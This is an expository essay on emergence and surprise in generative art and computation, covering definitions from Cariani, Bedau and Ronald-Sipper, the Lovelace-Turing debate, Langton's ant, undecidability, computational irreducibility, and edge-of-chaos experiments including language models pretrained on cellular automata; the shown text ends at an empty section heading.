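Self-organisation and weak emergence often occur together, but they are different. The square in Spreading Life organises itself without any cell directing the others, but a schoolchild could predict it. McKenzie lists self-organisation and unpredictability as separate characteristics that people associate with emergence, and notes that nobody has shown either to be necessary or sufficient for a system to have properties its parts lack.

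### Emergence relative to a model

The theorist Peter Cariani defines emergence relative to an observer's model of a system. The observer first writes down the system's possible states and how one leads to another, then uses this model to predict what the system will do. Any behaviour the model did not allow for is emergent. Because the observer writes the model down first, other people can check a claim of emergence against it.

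In *L’émergence de nouveaux signaux primitifs dans les systèmes neuronaux*, Cariani (1997) distinguishes two ways novelty can arise. In combinatoric emergence, existing elements form new combinations, such as a new string of letters from a fixed alphabet. In creative emergence, new kinds of element appear, as when the alphabet gains a letter. An observer can tell them apart by counting the independent quantities needed to describe the system, because only creative emergence increases that number.

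Suppose that 100 birds fly across a flat screen, each with two numbers for its position and one for its heading. A complete description takes 300 numbers both before and after the flock forms, so any novelty in the flock is combinatoric. The glider's novelty is also combinatoric, because the glider is a new arrangement of live and empty cells. Creative emergence is extremely rare in artificial systems. According to Soler-Adillon and Penny, Cariani identified only one case, the electrochemical devices that Gordon Pask built in the 1950s.

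If the observer's model is the program itself, including its starting state and seed, none of the three cases ever departs from it. Cariani accepted this and thought that the interesting emergent events involving computer simulations happen in people's minds, when a simulation changes how they think.

Even the polygon can qualify as emergent under a less complete model. If the observer models Nees's generator as a source of pure chance, the ten slanted lines behind each polygon are emergent. Because what counts as emergent depends so much on the observer's initial model, Cariani's requirement to write it down is useful.

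### Definitions for art

In *Emergence and Generative Art*, Gordon Monro (2009) calls emergence the "holy grail" of generative art. He describes the general idea as getting more out of a system, in some sense, than was put in. He finds none of the existing definitions well suited to discussing generative art and proposes one specifically for it.

The words "in some sense" are necessary because a program and a seed are enough to reproduce every line of *23-Ecke*, so the drawing contains no information that they lack. The same is true of any run of Life. However, a person can see more in the result than they could see in the instructions.

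Alan Dorin takes a similar view of art in *Generative Art and The Aesthetics of Emergence* (2005). He insists that emergence is "not a conjurer's trick" that depends on a hidden secret. A viewer may know everything about how the parts interact, and the combined result will still not be obvious. By that standard the flock and the glider are emergent, but the polygon is not, because someone who reads Nees's instructions would expect the tangle of lines they produce.

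### The design, observation and surprise test

Edmund Ronald, Moshe Sipper and Mathieu Capcarrère thought that artificial life researchers used the word too freely, and in 1999 they proposed a test for awarding it. They took their inspiration from Alan Turing, who had replaced the question of what intelligence is with a practical test based on conversation. A system passes theirs if it meets three conditions:

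- **Design:** the designer has built the system by describing local interactions between its components in a language, L1.
- **Observation:** an observer who fully knows the design describes the behaviour of the running system in another language, L2.
- **Surprise:** L1 and L2 are distinct, and the causal link between them is not obvious to the observer, who is therefore surprised.

For the flock, L1 contains neighbours, headings and distances, while L2 contains flocks that part and flow. The observer must know the design, so surprise that comes from not knowing the rules does not count.

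Ronald and colleagues applied the test to four systems. Simulated wasps passed because they followed a simple table of brick-laying rules but built nests strikingly like real ones. Langton's ant also passed. It walks over a grid, turning left or right according to the colour of each cell and repainting it. Over tens of thousands of moves, it builds a "highway", a repeating track that extends forever. A wall-following robot failed. Its designer, Luc Steels, had called the behaviour emergent because nothing in the robot sensed or used its distance from the wall. Ronald and colleagues replied that the robot had one routine for seeking walls and another for avoiding obstacles, and that anyone who knew this could easily deduce that it would follow walls.

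In their view, the flock was a clear case of emergence in 1987 but arguably no longer qualified by 1999, because so many people in computer graphics had used the technique that it had stopped surprising anyone.

The paper notes that people are easily surprised, so a moment of astonishment is not enough to pass the test. The result depends on how quickly the surprise fades, or how hard the observer has to work to connect L1 with L2. The glider does badly by this standard, even though it can delight a newcomer, because four steps on squared paper explain it completely. The ant's highway does much better, since following the rules by hand for thousands of moves would hardly make the track seem obvious. The polygon fails before it reaches the surprise criterion.

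| Definition | Flock | Glider | Polygon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property that the parts lack | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Strong emergence | No | No | No |
| Weak emergence (Bedau) | Probably | From most random starts, but not alone on an empty grid | No |
| Self-organisation | Yes | Yes, unless a player places it | No |
| Relative to a model (Cariani) | Only if the model is incomplete | Only if the model is incomplete | Only if the model is incomplete |
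| More comes out than an informed viewer sees in the rules | Yes | Yes | No |
| Design, observation, surprise | In 1987, but arguably not by 1999 | Only briefly | No |

### Whether emergence survives understanding

The flock's behaviour did not change between 1987 and 1999, so if it stopped being emergent, its observers had changed. Ronald and colleagues accept this and say that the diagnosis of emergence depends on how sophisticated the observer is. In a later paper, *Engineering, Emergent Engineering, and Artificial Life*, Ronald and Sipper write that emergence fades as people come to understand a process, perhaps over years.

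The verdict on the flock, though, seems to confuse knowing what the birds will do with understanding how the rules produce it. An animator who has used flocking software for ten years is no longer surprised when the birds flock, but may still be unable to explain how three rules about neighbours make a flock divide around a pillar and close up behind it. By the paper's own standard, which is how hard it is to connect the two languages, the flock might still pass.

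Artificial neural networks, the technology behind language models, show the opposite pattern. Ronald and Sipper discuss networks that classify patterns such as handwritten letters. Engineers had used these networks routinely for years and could list every connection and its strength. They still could not fully explain how a network classified examples it had never seen, so the networks continued to surprise them.

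Definitions that leave out the observer avoid the problem. A self-organised pattern is still self-organised on the hundredth viewing. The R pentomino's stabilisation at step 1,103 is still weakly emergent even though the result is now well known, because knowing it does not provide a shorter way to derive it. However, these definitions do not account for astonishment, which is what many artists care about.

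### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, argued that the word does more harm than good. Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Futility of Emergence*, attacks its use as an explanation. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People usually define emergence as high-level behaviour that arises from the interaction of many low-level elements. Taken literally, this fits everything larger than a quark.
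2. A person who learns that intelligence is "emergent" can make no new predictions about minds. The word describes no mechanism.
3. The word nevertheless feels like an answer, so people stop looking for one. Yudkowsky calls it "the junk food of curiosity".
4. Nobody should therefore offer emergence as an explanation.

He accepts the verb "emerge" in statements such as "chemistry emerges from interactions between atoms", because a detailed physical model supports the claim. He suggests deleting the word "emergent" from a sentence, or replacing it with "magical", to see whether the sentence loses any content.

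The first premise is true of the definition he quotes but not of every definition. McKenzie's definition excludes mass and electric charge, because the mass or charge of a whole is the sum of those of its parts. That exclusion is weaker than it looks, since "weighing more than a kilogram" can be a property of a brick but not of any of its atoms. Bedau's weak emergence is a better reply because it excludes circles, the growing square of Spreading Life and a glider alone on an empty grid, with a reason in each case.

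Defenders answer the second premise by saying that the word classifies explanations. Programmers call an algorithm recursive if it solves a problem by applying itself to smaller versions of the problem. Knowing that an algorithm is recursive isn't enough to write it, but it narrows the search. Similarly, calling flocking emergent places the explanation in how the birds interact and rules out a central plan. Dorin says that a flock needs no leader and no rule for managing the group.

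That claim has testable consequences. If a leader directs the flock, removing that bird should break it up, whereas removing any one bird should make little difference if the flock arises from local interactions. The same reasoning applies to Bedau's example of a traffic jam. When a transit strike puts too many cars on the road, a jam would form whichever cars were there. A jam behind a crash has a specific cause, and clearing the wreck ends the jam.

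The third premise is a complaint about how people behave, one that researchers in the field had already made. Ronald and colleagues quote the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who wrote in 1998 that people often invoke emergence "in an almost mystical sense". They add that diagnosing emergence should not excuse anyone from explaining what happened.

Yudkowsky's conclusion therefore holds for emergence as an explanation, and his critics mostly agree. But the word can still be useful as a description. "The flock's parting is emergent" passes his deletion test if it means that no rule mentions parting and no bird directs it, because "the flock parts" leaves out both facts.

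### A working definition and the evidence for it

A definition of emergence that covers drawings, simulations and language models has to be fairly plain, because they have little in common. The most practical one defines emergence as the appearance of large-scale patterns or behaviour that are not stated in the description of the parts. Weak emergence is the stricter case in which nobody can derive the behaviour without running the system. Neither definition includes surprise, so whether emergence causes it is still an open question.

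In this sense, the flock and the glider are emergent even after they become familiar, but the tangled look of Nees's polygons is not, because his instructions specify it.

Several kinds of evidence would support a claim of emergence:

- The rules, read in full, do not contain the pattern or anything that directly asks for it.
- The pattern returns when the seed or starting state changes.
- The pattern disappears when somebody stops the parts from influencing one another, for example by making every bird ignore its neighbours.
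- For weak emergence, people have looked for a shorter derivation and failed to find one. This can never be conclusive unless someone proves that there is none.

A claim of surprise needs separate evidence, ideally a record of what people expected before the run. Ronald and colleagues suggest that their test could include such a step.

Bedau gives an example of why repetition matters. Suppose an irregular mess of cells in Life happens to emit six evenly spaced gliders in a row. A glider gun can emit an identical stream, so a person who saw only the six gliders could not tell which had made them. The gliders from the mess have no explanation beyond the history of each cell, and a small change to the starting pattern could easily have prevented them. The gun would have kept producing gliders even if something had destroyed the first six, and many different arrangements of cells work as guns.

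A language model's rules are much harder to check than those of the Game of Life, because nobody can simply read them from its weights. The mentions of goblins in ChatGPT's answers could easily have passed for an emergent quirk if OpenAI's staff had not found the training reward that caused them.

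## Why designers can be surprised by rules they wrote themselves

In 1843, Ada Lovelace published a long set of notes on the Analytical Engine, a programmable calculating machine that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. She wanted to guard against exaggerated ideas of its powers, and she wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything". Her argument runs roughly as follows:

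1. The engine can do only what people know how to order it to do.
2. It can follow a piece of mathematical reasoning, but it cannot anticipate a mathematical truth.
3. It therefore only makes available what people are already acquainted with.
4. So the engine originates nothing.

Turing (1950) answered her in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He thought a better version of the objection was that a machine can never "take us by surprise", and he replied to that version:

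1. People who believe this assume that whoever knows a fact also knows all its consequences at once.
2. That assumption is false, because working out consequences takes effort.
3. Machines do surprise Turing, "with great frequency", because he does not calculate carefully enough what to expect.
4. So a person can know how a machine works and still be surprised by what it does.

Designers who expect to know what their rules will produce because they wrote them are assuming that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences. This assumption is easy to refute. Anyone who can multiply knows enough to work out that 8,633 is 89 × 97, but hardly anyone sees it at a glance. Turing accepted that the assumption is often useful, but thought mathematicians and philosophers were especially likely to forget that it is false.

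Turing's own surprises are weaker evidence than his argument. He admitted that they came from hurried calculations, in which he might assume, for example, that two voltages were equal, and more care would have prevented some of them. He also described a small program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to predict its replies to new numbers from its earlier ones. But this challenged people who had not seen the program. A better test of his claim would be a rule that is completely known and too simple to misread.

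### Langton's ant

Christopher Langton, who later organised the first workshop on artificial life, described such a rule in 1986. The "ant" is a marker that stands on one cell of an endless grid and faces in one of four directions. At each step:

- On a white cell, it turns right, paints the cell black and moves forward one cell.
- On a black cell, it turns left, paints the cell white and moves forward one cell.

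Suppose that every cell is white and the ant faces north. In the first four steps it turns right four times, paints a two-by-two block black and returns to the cell where it started. That cell is now black, so at step 5 the ant turns left, paints it white again and heads west. Three more white cells give three more right turns, which bring it back to the same cell at step 8 (# is a black cell, and the ant is on the middle cell each time):

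```
Start    Step 4   Step 8
...      ...      ##.
...      .##      #.#
...      .##      .##
```

At step 8, the ant's pattern looks the same when rotated by half a turn, and this symmetry comes and goes for about the first 500 steps. Gale, Propp and colleagues show it at steps 184, 368 and 472 in *Further Travels with My Ant* (1995), and remark that it still lacked a satisfying explanation. The ant then wanders with no visible order until about step 10,000, when it begins to build the "highway". It repeats the same 104 steps, each time ending two cells further along both horizontally and vertically, so it travels diagonally and leaves a regular track.

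The ant's disordered phase uses no random numbers, and its rule has no hidden part. Langton's *Studying artificial life with cellular automata* explains that the behaviour is complex because the ant "keeps running into its own path". Each turn depends on colours left by earlier turns. Langton did not find all the behaviour himself. After Langton demonstrated his ants at a conference in Los Alamos, Jim Propp discovered that a single ant could also build something resembling a spider's web.

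In every simulation so far that began with a finite number of black cells, the ant has ended up on the highway. Whether it always does was still an open problem in June 2026, according to Etse (2026), in *How Long Can the Escaping Ant Be Confined?*. These simulations are good evidence that it does, but they could mislead. Lutfalla (2025), in *Sideways on the highways*, describes a related ant whose cells have six states instead of two. It builds a highway from some finite patterns, but from others it walks around a rectangle that grows forever.

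A small change to the rule can also make the ant's behavior easy to predict. If the ant goes straight ahead on a black cell instead of turning left, it counts in binary (Turk, 2025, *Vants and Turmites*). White cells stand for 0 and black cells for 1, and its path spells out 1, 2, 3 and so on. The two rules are equally short, and their wording doesn't show which is hard to predict.

People give at least three reasons why a system like the ant might be unpredictable: sensitivity to the starting state, undecidability and computational irreducibility. These are easy to confuse, and each rules out less prediction than it may seem to.

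### Sensitivity to the starting state

The central feature of chaos is sensitivity to the starting state, which means that small differences at the start grow into large ones. For example, suppose we repeatedly double a number between 0 and 1, dropping any whole-number part each time. Starting from 0.37, this gives 0.74, 0.48, 0.96, 0.92 and so on. Any error in the starting number also doubles at each step. An error of one millionth grows to about one thousandth after 10 steps, and to about half of the whole range after 19. Measuring the starting number ten times more precisely delays this growth by only three or four steps.

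Multiplying the starting number by 2^n and dropping the whole-number part still gives the exact number after n steps, without computing the steps in between. Sensitivity to the starting state therefore prevents accurate prediction by people who know that state only approximately, such as weather forecasters, but not by itself for a programmer, who can know it exactly.

Experience with one starting pattern can be of limited use in predicting what a rule will do from a similar one. *Ants on the highway* (Gajardo, Lutfalla and Rao, 2024) reports that when Langton's ant starts with a single black cell within three cells of it, the disordered phase mostly lasts between 1,000 and 100,000 steps, depending on which cell is black. Someone who had watched one of these runs would have a poor idea of how long the next would take, but would be right to expect a highway at the end.

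### Questions that no general method can answer

In the 1930s, Turing proved that no general method can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. This is the halting problem, and the proof goes like this:

1. Suppose that someone has written a checker that always gives the right answer.
2. Use it to write another program, called Contrary, which takes the text of any program as its input. Contrary runs the checker to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own text. If the answer is yes, Contrary runs forever. If the answer is no, Contrary stops.
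3. Now give Contrary its own text. If the checker's answer is that Contrary stops, it runs forever. If the answer is that it runs forever, it stops.
4. The checker is wrong in either case, so no such checker can exist.

A question like this one, which no general method can answer, is called undecidable. In *Complexity of Langton's Ant*, Gajardo, Moreira and Goles showed that some questions about the ant are undecidable too. They arranged black and white cells into logic gates, the basic parts of a computer. As the ant passes through a gate, the colours of the input cells determine its path, and the path determines whether it changes the colour of the output cell. By combining enough gates, they could make the ant carry out any computation that a computer can. There is therefore no general method for determining whether a given pattern of cells will ever appear.

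This result requires a starting grid with infinitely many black cells, although a finite description can specify them. If the ant always reaches the highway from a finite pattern, we can answer any question about finite patterns by running the ant until the highway begins and then working out the rest by arithmetic. The ant does reach the highway from an empty grid, so its whole future there is decidable.

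Undecidability is the only one of the three limits with a complete proof, but the proof concerns whole classes of questions and does not show that any particular program is unpredictable. A program that prints one word and stops is easy to predict, and it is possible to write checkers that work on many programs. A designer can't use the theorem to tell whether predicting one program from one starting state is easy, hard or something nobody can do yet.

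### Computational irreducibility

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, calls a process computationally irreducible if the only way to find out what it will do is to go through as many steps of computation as the process itself. His main examples are rows of black and white cells. A rule sets the next colour of each cell from its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of colours, so there are 2^8 = 256 such rules, which Wolfram numbered from 0 to 255.

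Matthew Cook proved that rule 110 can carry out any computation, given a suitable starting row. Wolfram conjectures that the same is true of every process, in a computer or in nature, that does not settle into a constant or repeating pattern. He infers that there is no shortcut for working out what these processes will do. Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022), in *Setting the Demons Loose*, objects that Wolfram never defines precisely what counts as a step and gives no formal proof.

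A pattern can look random and still be predictable without running every step. Tabatabaei Ghomi uses rule 90 to illustrate Wolfram's class of random-looking patterns, but rule 90 has such a shortcut. The rule makes a cell black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black in the previous step. After two steps, a cell is black if exactly one of the cells two places away was black at the start. The same holds for cells 4 places away after 4 steps, 8 places away after 8 steps, and so on for every power of two. Anyone can therefore jump ahead 1,000 steps in six moves of 512, 256, 128, 64, 32 and 8 steps.

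The evidence for Langton's ant is better. Gajardo and colleagues proved that predicting whether it will ever visit a given cell is at least as hard as computing the output of any logic circuit. Computer scientists widely believe that for some circuits this computation can't be shortened drastically, even with many processors working at once. But the proof applies to the hardest starting patterns, which don't include the empty grid.

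Even when a process has no shortcut, a designer can run a copy of it in advance. Anyone who has run Langton's ant for 11,000 steps on an empty grid can predict the next such run perfectly. Irreducibility can therefore make predicting the outcome take a lot of computation, but not make it impossible. It explains surprise best when the designer has not run the program from that starting state before, or lacks the time or computing power to do so.

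### Does irreducibility make a system unpredictable?

Wolfram moves from irreducibility to unpredictability, and Bedau uses the same idea to support weak emergence, the kind in which only simulation reveals the outcome. Tabatabaei Ghomi thinks that both steps fail. His argument is:

1. Irreducibility can be made precise in several ways, but each rules out prediction only for all cases, over unlimited time or with perfect precision.
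2. Scientific predictions never meet those standards, and people still count them as successful.
3. So an irreducible process can be predictable in the ordinary sense.
4. If emergence requires only that perfect prediction is impossible, every natural process is emergent. If it requires more than that, irreducibility cannot guarantee it.

In one precise version, irreducibility is a form of the halting problem, which rules out only a method that works for every case. In another, no procedure takes fewer steps than running the system itself as the length of the run increases without limit. On a short run, a procedure that is slower in the long term may still finish first. In a third, prediction is like finding the shortest route through many towns, where exact answers can take impossibly long but good approximate answers are often quick to find.

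Tabatabaei Ghomi argues that predictability comes in degrees, as the quality of ordinary predictions does. He illustrates ordinary prediction with the Brier score, which weather forecasters use. It adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a forecaster gave and what happened, then averages them over the days. In his example, 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible score. Two forecasters both predict the weather correctly on six days out of ten, but one is always 60% confident and scores 0.48, while the other is always 90% confident and scores 0.66. Neither is perfect, but the first is clearly better.

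Requiring perfectly precise predictions does not make weak emergence trivial for computer programs. That standard is hopeless for the weather, since no thermometer gives an exact temperature, but it is reasonable for a program. Every cell in Conway's Game of Life, for example, is exactly live or empty. A lone glider's behavior can be predicted exactly without a simulation, but as far as anyone knows, the R pentomino's cannot.

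This reply seems to answer the charge of triviality, but only for systems whose state can be known exactly. It does not answer the other point, that a process can be irreducible in its details and still allow good approximate forecasts. An approximate forecast may be enough for someone who wants to know roughly how many cells will be live, but not for someone who needs to know whether a program will delete a particular file.

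### Predicting the outline without the details

Some features of the ant's path follow from the rule without any simulation. Leonid Bunimovich and Serge Troubetzkoy proved in 1992 that the ant can never stay inside a finite area, whatever the starting colours. A short version of the argument is:

1. Suppose that the ant did stay inside a finite area. The area has a finite number of possible states, so one of them must recur. The rule also determines each state's predecessor, so the ant must repeat one loop forever and visit every cell on it again and again.
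2. Consider the rightmost cell in the top row of the loop. The ant never visits the cell above it or the cell to its right.
3. The ant turns at every step, so its moves alternate between horizontal and vertical, and it always enters a given cell in the same one of these two ways. If it enters this cell horizontally, it must come from the left and leave downwards, which is a right turn.
4. The cell changes colour at every visit, so the next time the ant must turn left. That takes it upwards, into the cell it never visits. If it enters the cell vertically instead, the same reasoning takes it out to the right.

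The supposition therefore leads to a contradiction. Etse gives limits on the ant's escape time. The ant leaves a strip two cells high and n cells long within 6(n − 1) steps, so it can stay in a strip of ten columns for at most 54 steps.

Gale and colleagues prove something similar about ants whose cells have more than two states. One such ant turns left on the first two visits to a cell and right on the next two, then repeats the cycle. Every time it returns to its starting point, the whole pattern has mirror symmetry. The same is true of any such ant whose list of turns has lefts and rights in runs of even length, counting the end of the list as joined to its beginning. A reader can check this condition from the rule alone, without knowing how large the pattern will be or when the ant will return.

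Looking at a system less closely can also reveal predictable features. Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld showed in 2006 that merging neighbouring cells into larger ones can turn an apparently irreducible automaton into a simple one. Rule 110, for example, can become rule 0, which turns every cell white. The result is easy to predict, but it may leave out most of what made the original interesting. In the philosopher Philippe Huneman's account, emergence requires both unpredictable details and stable regularities at a larger scale. Tabatabaei Ghomi finds the idea appealing, but he sees no objective way to decide how much detail an observer may discard.

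### Whether surprise shows that a machine originated something

Turing showed that designers can be surprised, but Lovelace had not denied it. She pointed out in her notes that the Analytical Engine could solve a formula nobody had already worked out. She also imagined people inventing arbitrary mathematical laws and using the engine to get results "which we might not otherwise have thought of", although she expected little practical use from this. Her objection was about where the results come from, and it did not require people to know all the consequences of what they know.

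Surprise is poor evidence that its source was creative. A person who multiplies two ten-digit numbers on a pocket calculator could not have predicted the answer, but would not credit the calculator with originating it. An engineer who makes a careless assumption about a voltage may be astonished by an ordinary reading. Turing expected critics to say that such surprises come from a creative act by the person who is surprised. He replied that this is equally true when the surprise comes from another person or a book. That is a fair defence of machines, but it also implies that people cannot tell from their surprise whether its source was creative.

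Turing's stronger reply to the demand for real novelty was that nobody can be certain their own original work did not grow out of what they were taught, or out of following well-known principles. If depending on earlier instruction disqualifies a machine, it may disqualify people too.

Lovelace's claim that a machine cannot anticipate mathematical truths is easier to test, and it is no longer true of machines in general. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine described this as the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model, and noted that mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks. The result was new to people, and the model's developers knew how to train it but not how to specify the counterexample.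 A defender of Lovelace could still say that the model only carried out the calculations they had ordered.

### The Lovelace Test

In 2001, Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci proposed a test of whether a machine originates anything, and named it after Lovelace. A machine passes if it meets these conditions:

- It produces some output, such as a story.
- The output is not a fluke caused by a hardware fault, and the machine can repeat the process that led to it.
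- The designer, or someone with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how the machine produced the output from its structure, stored knowledge and basic functions.

The test requires more than surprise, because a designer who is surprised at first may find the explanation later. Bringsjord and Ferrucci built a program called Brutus that wrote short stories, but it fails the test because they could explain how it produced them.

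The main objection is that the test measures the designer's ignorance. If one engineer cannot explain an output but a better-informed colleague can, the same machine passes with one designer and fails with the other. OpenAI's models might have passed because of their goblin habit until staff traced it to a training reward, even though that discovery did not change the models. Defenders can reply that the designer is allowed time and resources to investigate, so a brief failure to explain an output does not count. That makes the test fairer, but the result still depends on the tools available at the time.

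Whether a program passes also depends on what counts as an explanation. If a complete record of the program's steps is enough, no ordinary program can pass, because its designer can always produce that record. If the designer must also explain in general terms why those steps led to that output, passing becomes too easy. Langton's ant might pass, because nobody can explain why it seems to reach the highway from every finite pattern. A neural network that repeatedly misreads the same handwritten 7 as a 1 might also pass, if its engineers cannot work out why.

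## Whether surprise concentrates between order and disorder

Designers who want surprises cannot tell from a rule's wording whether its results will be hard to predict. A popular suggestion is to look for interesting behaviour between order and disorder, at what many writers call "the edge of chaos". On this view, a very regular system is dull because anyone can see what comes next, and a very random one is dull because its results soon look alike, as Nees's polygons do after a few dozen.

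A system has a literal edge between order and disorder if varying one quantity makes something else change sharply at a particular value. Otherwise, "edge" is only a figure of speech for a mixture of order and disorder. Nees's *Schotter* contains such a mixture, but its disorder grows smoothly, so it has no edge.

### Order and complexity in theories of art

In his 1933 book *Aesthetic Measure*, the mathematician George David Birkhoff proposed that an object's aesthetic value is its order divided by its complexity, M = O/C. For a polygon, C is the number of different straight lines that contain its sides, and O adds up points for features such as symmetry and balance. A square gets 6 points for order and has 4 lines, so it scores 1.5, the highest of the 90 polygons Birkhoff ranked. One of Nees's polygons has up to 23 lines and hardly any symmetry, so it would score around zero or below. The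 ratio is highest for orderly figures with few parts and has no peak between order and disorder, although people sometimes cite Birkhoff as an ancestor of the idea that beauty lies between the two.

In the 1970s, the psychologist Daniel Berlyne argued that people's enjoyment of something rises with its novelty, complexity and surprisingness up to a moderate level, then falls, forming an upside-down U. Surprise is one of the causes of enjoyment in this theory, so the curve implies that people enjoy moderate surprise most. It does not imply that moderately ordered things are the most surprising.

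Galanter ranked generative systems by effective complexity, a measure from the physicist Murray Gell-Mann. It is the length of a concise description of something's regularities alone. A row of As has one trivial regularity and a random string has almost none, so both score near zero. An older measure, algorithmic complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces something. A short loop can print a row of As, but a random string has no pattern to shorten the program, which must contain the whole string. By this measure, random typing is more complex than Shakespeare, which is not what people usually mean by "complex".

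Galanter put tilings and LeWitt's combinations at the ordered end of his ranking, and chance collages and William Burroughs's cut-up texts at the disordered end. He put genetic algorithms, cellular automata and neural networks in the middle, where effective complexity is highest. He made these placements by general judgement, not calculation. For example, he classed a dice game attributed to Mozart as disordered, even though its 176 prepared bars give it plenty of order. He also insisted that complex systems are not "better than" simple ones.

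Some critics of effective complexity object that what counts as a regularity depends on the observer. Generative systems make this problem worse. The early trail of Langton's ant looks disordered, but it is completely regular to anyone who knows the rule. Researchers often measure complexity with a compression program such as gzip, which detects repetition but would not find the ant's rule.

### Langton's λ

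Langton wanted a number that could be calculated from a cellular automaton's rules without running it. The rules list every possible combination of states for a cell and its neighbours, along with the state that the cell takes next. One state, usually the empty one, is chosen as the quiet state. Langton's λ (lambda) is the share of entries in the list that lead to any other state.

The list for Conway's Game of Life has 512 entries. These lead to a live cell:

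- **Births:** an empty cell with exactly three live neighbours. There are 56 ways to choose three neighbours out of eight.
- **Survivals:** a live cell with two or three live neighbours. There are 28 ways to choose two and 56 ways to choose three, which makes 84.

The total is 140, so λ = 140/512, or about 0.27.

Langton sampled many two-dimensional automata at different values of λ. *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos* (Mitchell, Hraber and Crutchfield, 1993) describes what he found. At low λ, typical automata soon stop changing. As λ rises, they fall into short cycles, then produce long-lived complex patterns, and finally look random. Langton compared this change to the melting of a solid. He conjectured that automata capable of complex computation are most likely to lie near the critical value of λ, because computation requires both storing and moving information.

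William Wootters and Langton later found evidence of a sharp transition at a λ of about 0.27 in one class of two-dimensional automata. The Game of Life has a similar λ, but it is deterministic and has two states per cell, whereas the automata in that class involve chance and have infinitely many states per cell. In Langton's own samples, the averages changed without a sharp jump.

λ is also a poor guide to any single rule. Suppose that a cell is live at the next step if exactly four of its eight neighbours are live now, whether or not the cell itself is live. There are 70 ways to choose four neighbours out of eight, and the cell can be live or empty, so 140 of the 512 entries lead to a live cell. This rule has exactly the same λ as Conway's. But a cell just outside a rectangle touches at most three cells inside it, so no pattern can ever spread beyond the rectangle that first contained it.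 Every finite pattern must eventually die or repeat in place. The rule allows no gliders and no glider guns.

### Evolved automata and the critical value

In 1988, Norman Packard tested Langton's idea with a genetic algorithm, which scores a population of candidates, discards the worst and replaces them with recombined and slightly altered copies of the others. Each candidate was a rule for updating a row of cells, each in state 0 or 1. The rule determined a cell's next state from the states of seven cells, the cell itself and three on each side, so its table had 2^7 = 128 entries.

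The task was to find out whether a row started with more 1s than 0s. A successful rule would turn every cell to 1 if it did and to 0 if it did not. This is hard because each cell responds only to its neighbours, while the answer depends on the whole row.

Packard started with rules spread evenly over all values of λ. After 100 generations, the rules had gathered around 0.24 and 0.83, close to the two regions, around 0.25 and 0.80, where the average behaviour of such automata changes between order and chaos. He concluded that evolution tends to select rules near the transition to chaos when a task needs complex computation.

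Mitchell and colleagues ran a similar experiment 30 times, with 100 rules in each population, and tested every rule on 300 random starting rows of 149 cells. Their rules gathered around 0.43 and 0.57, and none were left in the two critical regions. They also argued that a good rule for this task should have a λ close to 1/2:

1. The task treats 0s and 1s symmetrically.
2. Suppose that a rule has a λ below 1/2. More of its entries then lead to 0 than to 1.
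3. For some rows with a majority of 1s, the rule therefore reduces the number of 1s.
4. This can push the row below half 1s. A rule that otherwise works will then turn every cell to 0, which is the wrong answer.
5. A λ above 1/2 causes the opposite mistake.

A rule that Peter Gács, Georgy Kurdyumov and Leonid Levin had designed by hand fits this argument. Its λ is exactly 1/2, which is in the middle of the chaotic region according to the averages, but the rule settles into an orderly pattern. It scored about 0.98 out of 1, while no evolved rule scored above 0.95.

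The evolved rules ended up with λ on either side of 1/2 because they specialised. Those with a low λ turned most cells to 0 unless there was a large block of 1s, which they enlarged. Those with a high λ did the reverse.

Some clustering near 1/2 would have happened even without selection. About 16 million times as many rules have 64 non-quiet entries out of 128 as have 32, so random changes push a population towards 1/2. When Mitchell and colleagues switched off selection, the rules had largely drifted there by generation 10.

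They never found out why Packard's results were different. They could not obtain all the details of his procedure, and adding a mechanism like the one he had used to keep his population diverse changed little. Their experiment and the symmetry argument remove his evidence but do not refute Langton's general idea. The best λ for a task of this kind depends on the task, so this one was a poor test of whether complex computation in general happens near a critical value.

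### Training language models on cellular automata

In *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024) tested whether patterns between order and chaos make better training material. They trained separate copies of GPT-2, an early language model, each on the output of one of Wolfram's 256 rules for rows of black and white cells. They then froze all but the input and output layers of each model, and trained those layers on an easy and a hard puzzle about changing shapes and on predicting moves in chess games between strong players.

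Models trained on more complex patterns generally did better on all three tasks. The complexity measure counted distinct substrings, so patterns that are harder to compress scored higher. On average, models trained on chaotic and complex rules did better than those trained on uniform and repetitive ones, and models trained on complex rules did best at chess.

The paper concludes that there is a "sweet spot" of complexity. Showing this requires evidence that performance falls again at high complexity, not just a positive correlation. The evidence for a fall is that models trained on certain chaotic rules, including 105, 146 and 150, did worse at chess and the hard puzzle. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these rules may be too random to learn from. That is doubtful for rule 150, which has the same kind of shortcut as rule 90. It makes a cell black if an odd number of the three cells above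 it are black. Rule 105 is the same rule with the result reversed. The paper also cites Mitchell and colleagues for the finding that rules near the edge of chaos are more capable, but they concluded the opposite.

Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, varied complexity more systematically. Their automata ran on a 12-by-12 grid with ten states per cell, and each automaton's rule was a small random neural network. They sorted the automata's output by how much gzip could compress it, trained language models on 164 million tokens of it, and then trained the models on ordinary text, mathematics or code.

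This first stage made models of 1.6 to 3 billion parameters 4–6% better by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. It even beat a first stage of 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text. The best level of complexity depended on what came next:

| Later training material | Compressed size of that material | Best automata, by compressed size |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 60–70% of the original | 50% or more |
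| Code | 32% of the original | 30–40% |

The best automata were of intermediate complexity for code but in the most complex group for web text, so the experiment did not find a point beyond which more complexity does harm for web text. Lee and colleagues suggest matching the complexity of the automata to that of the later material, which differs from the idea that a single edge between order and disorder is best for everything.

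### Looking for a phase transition in generated text

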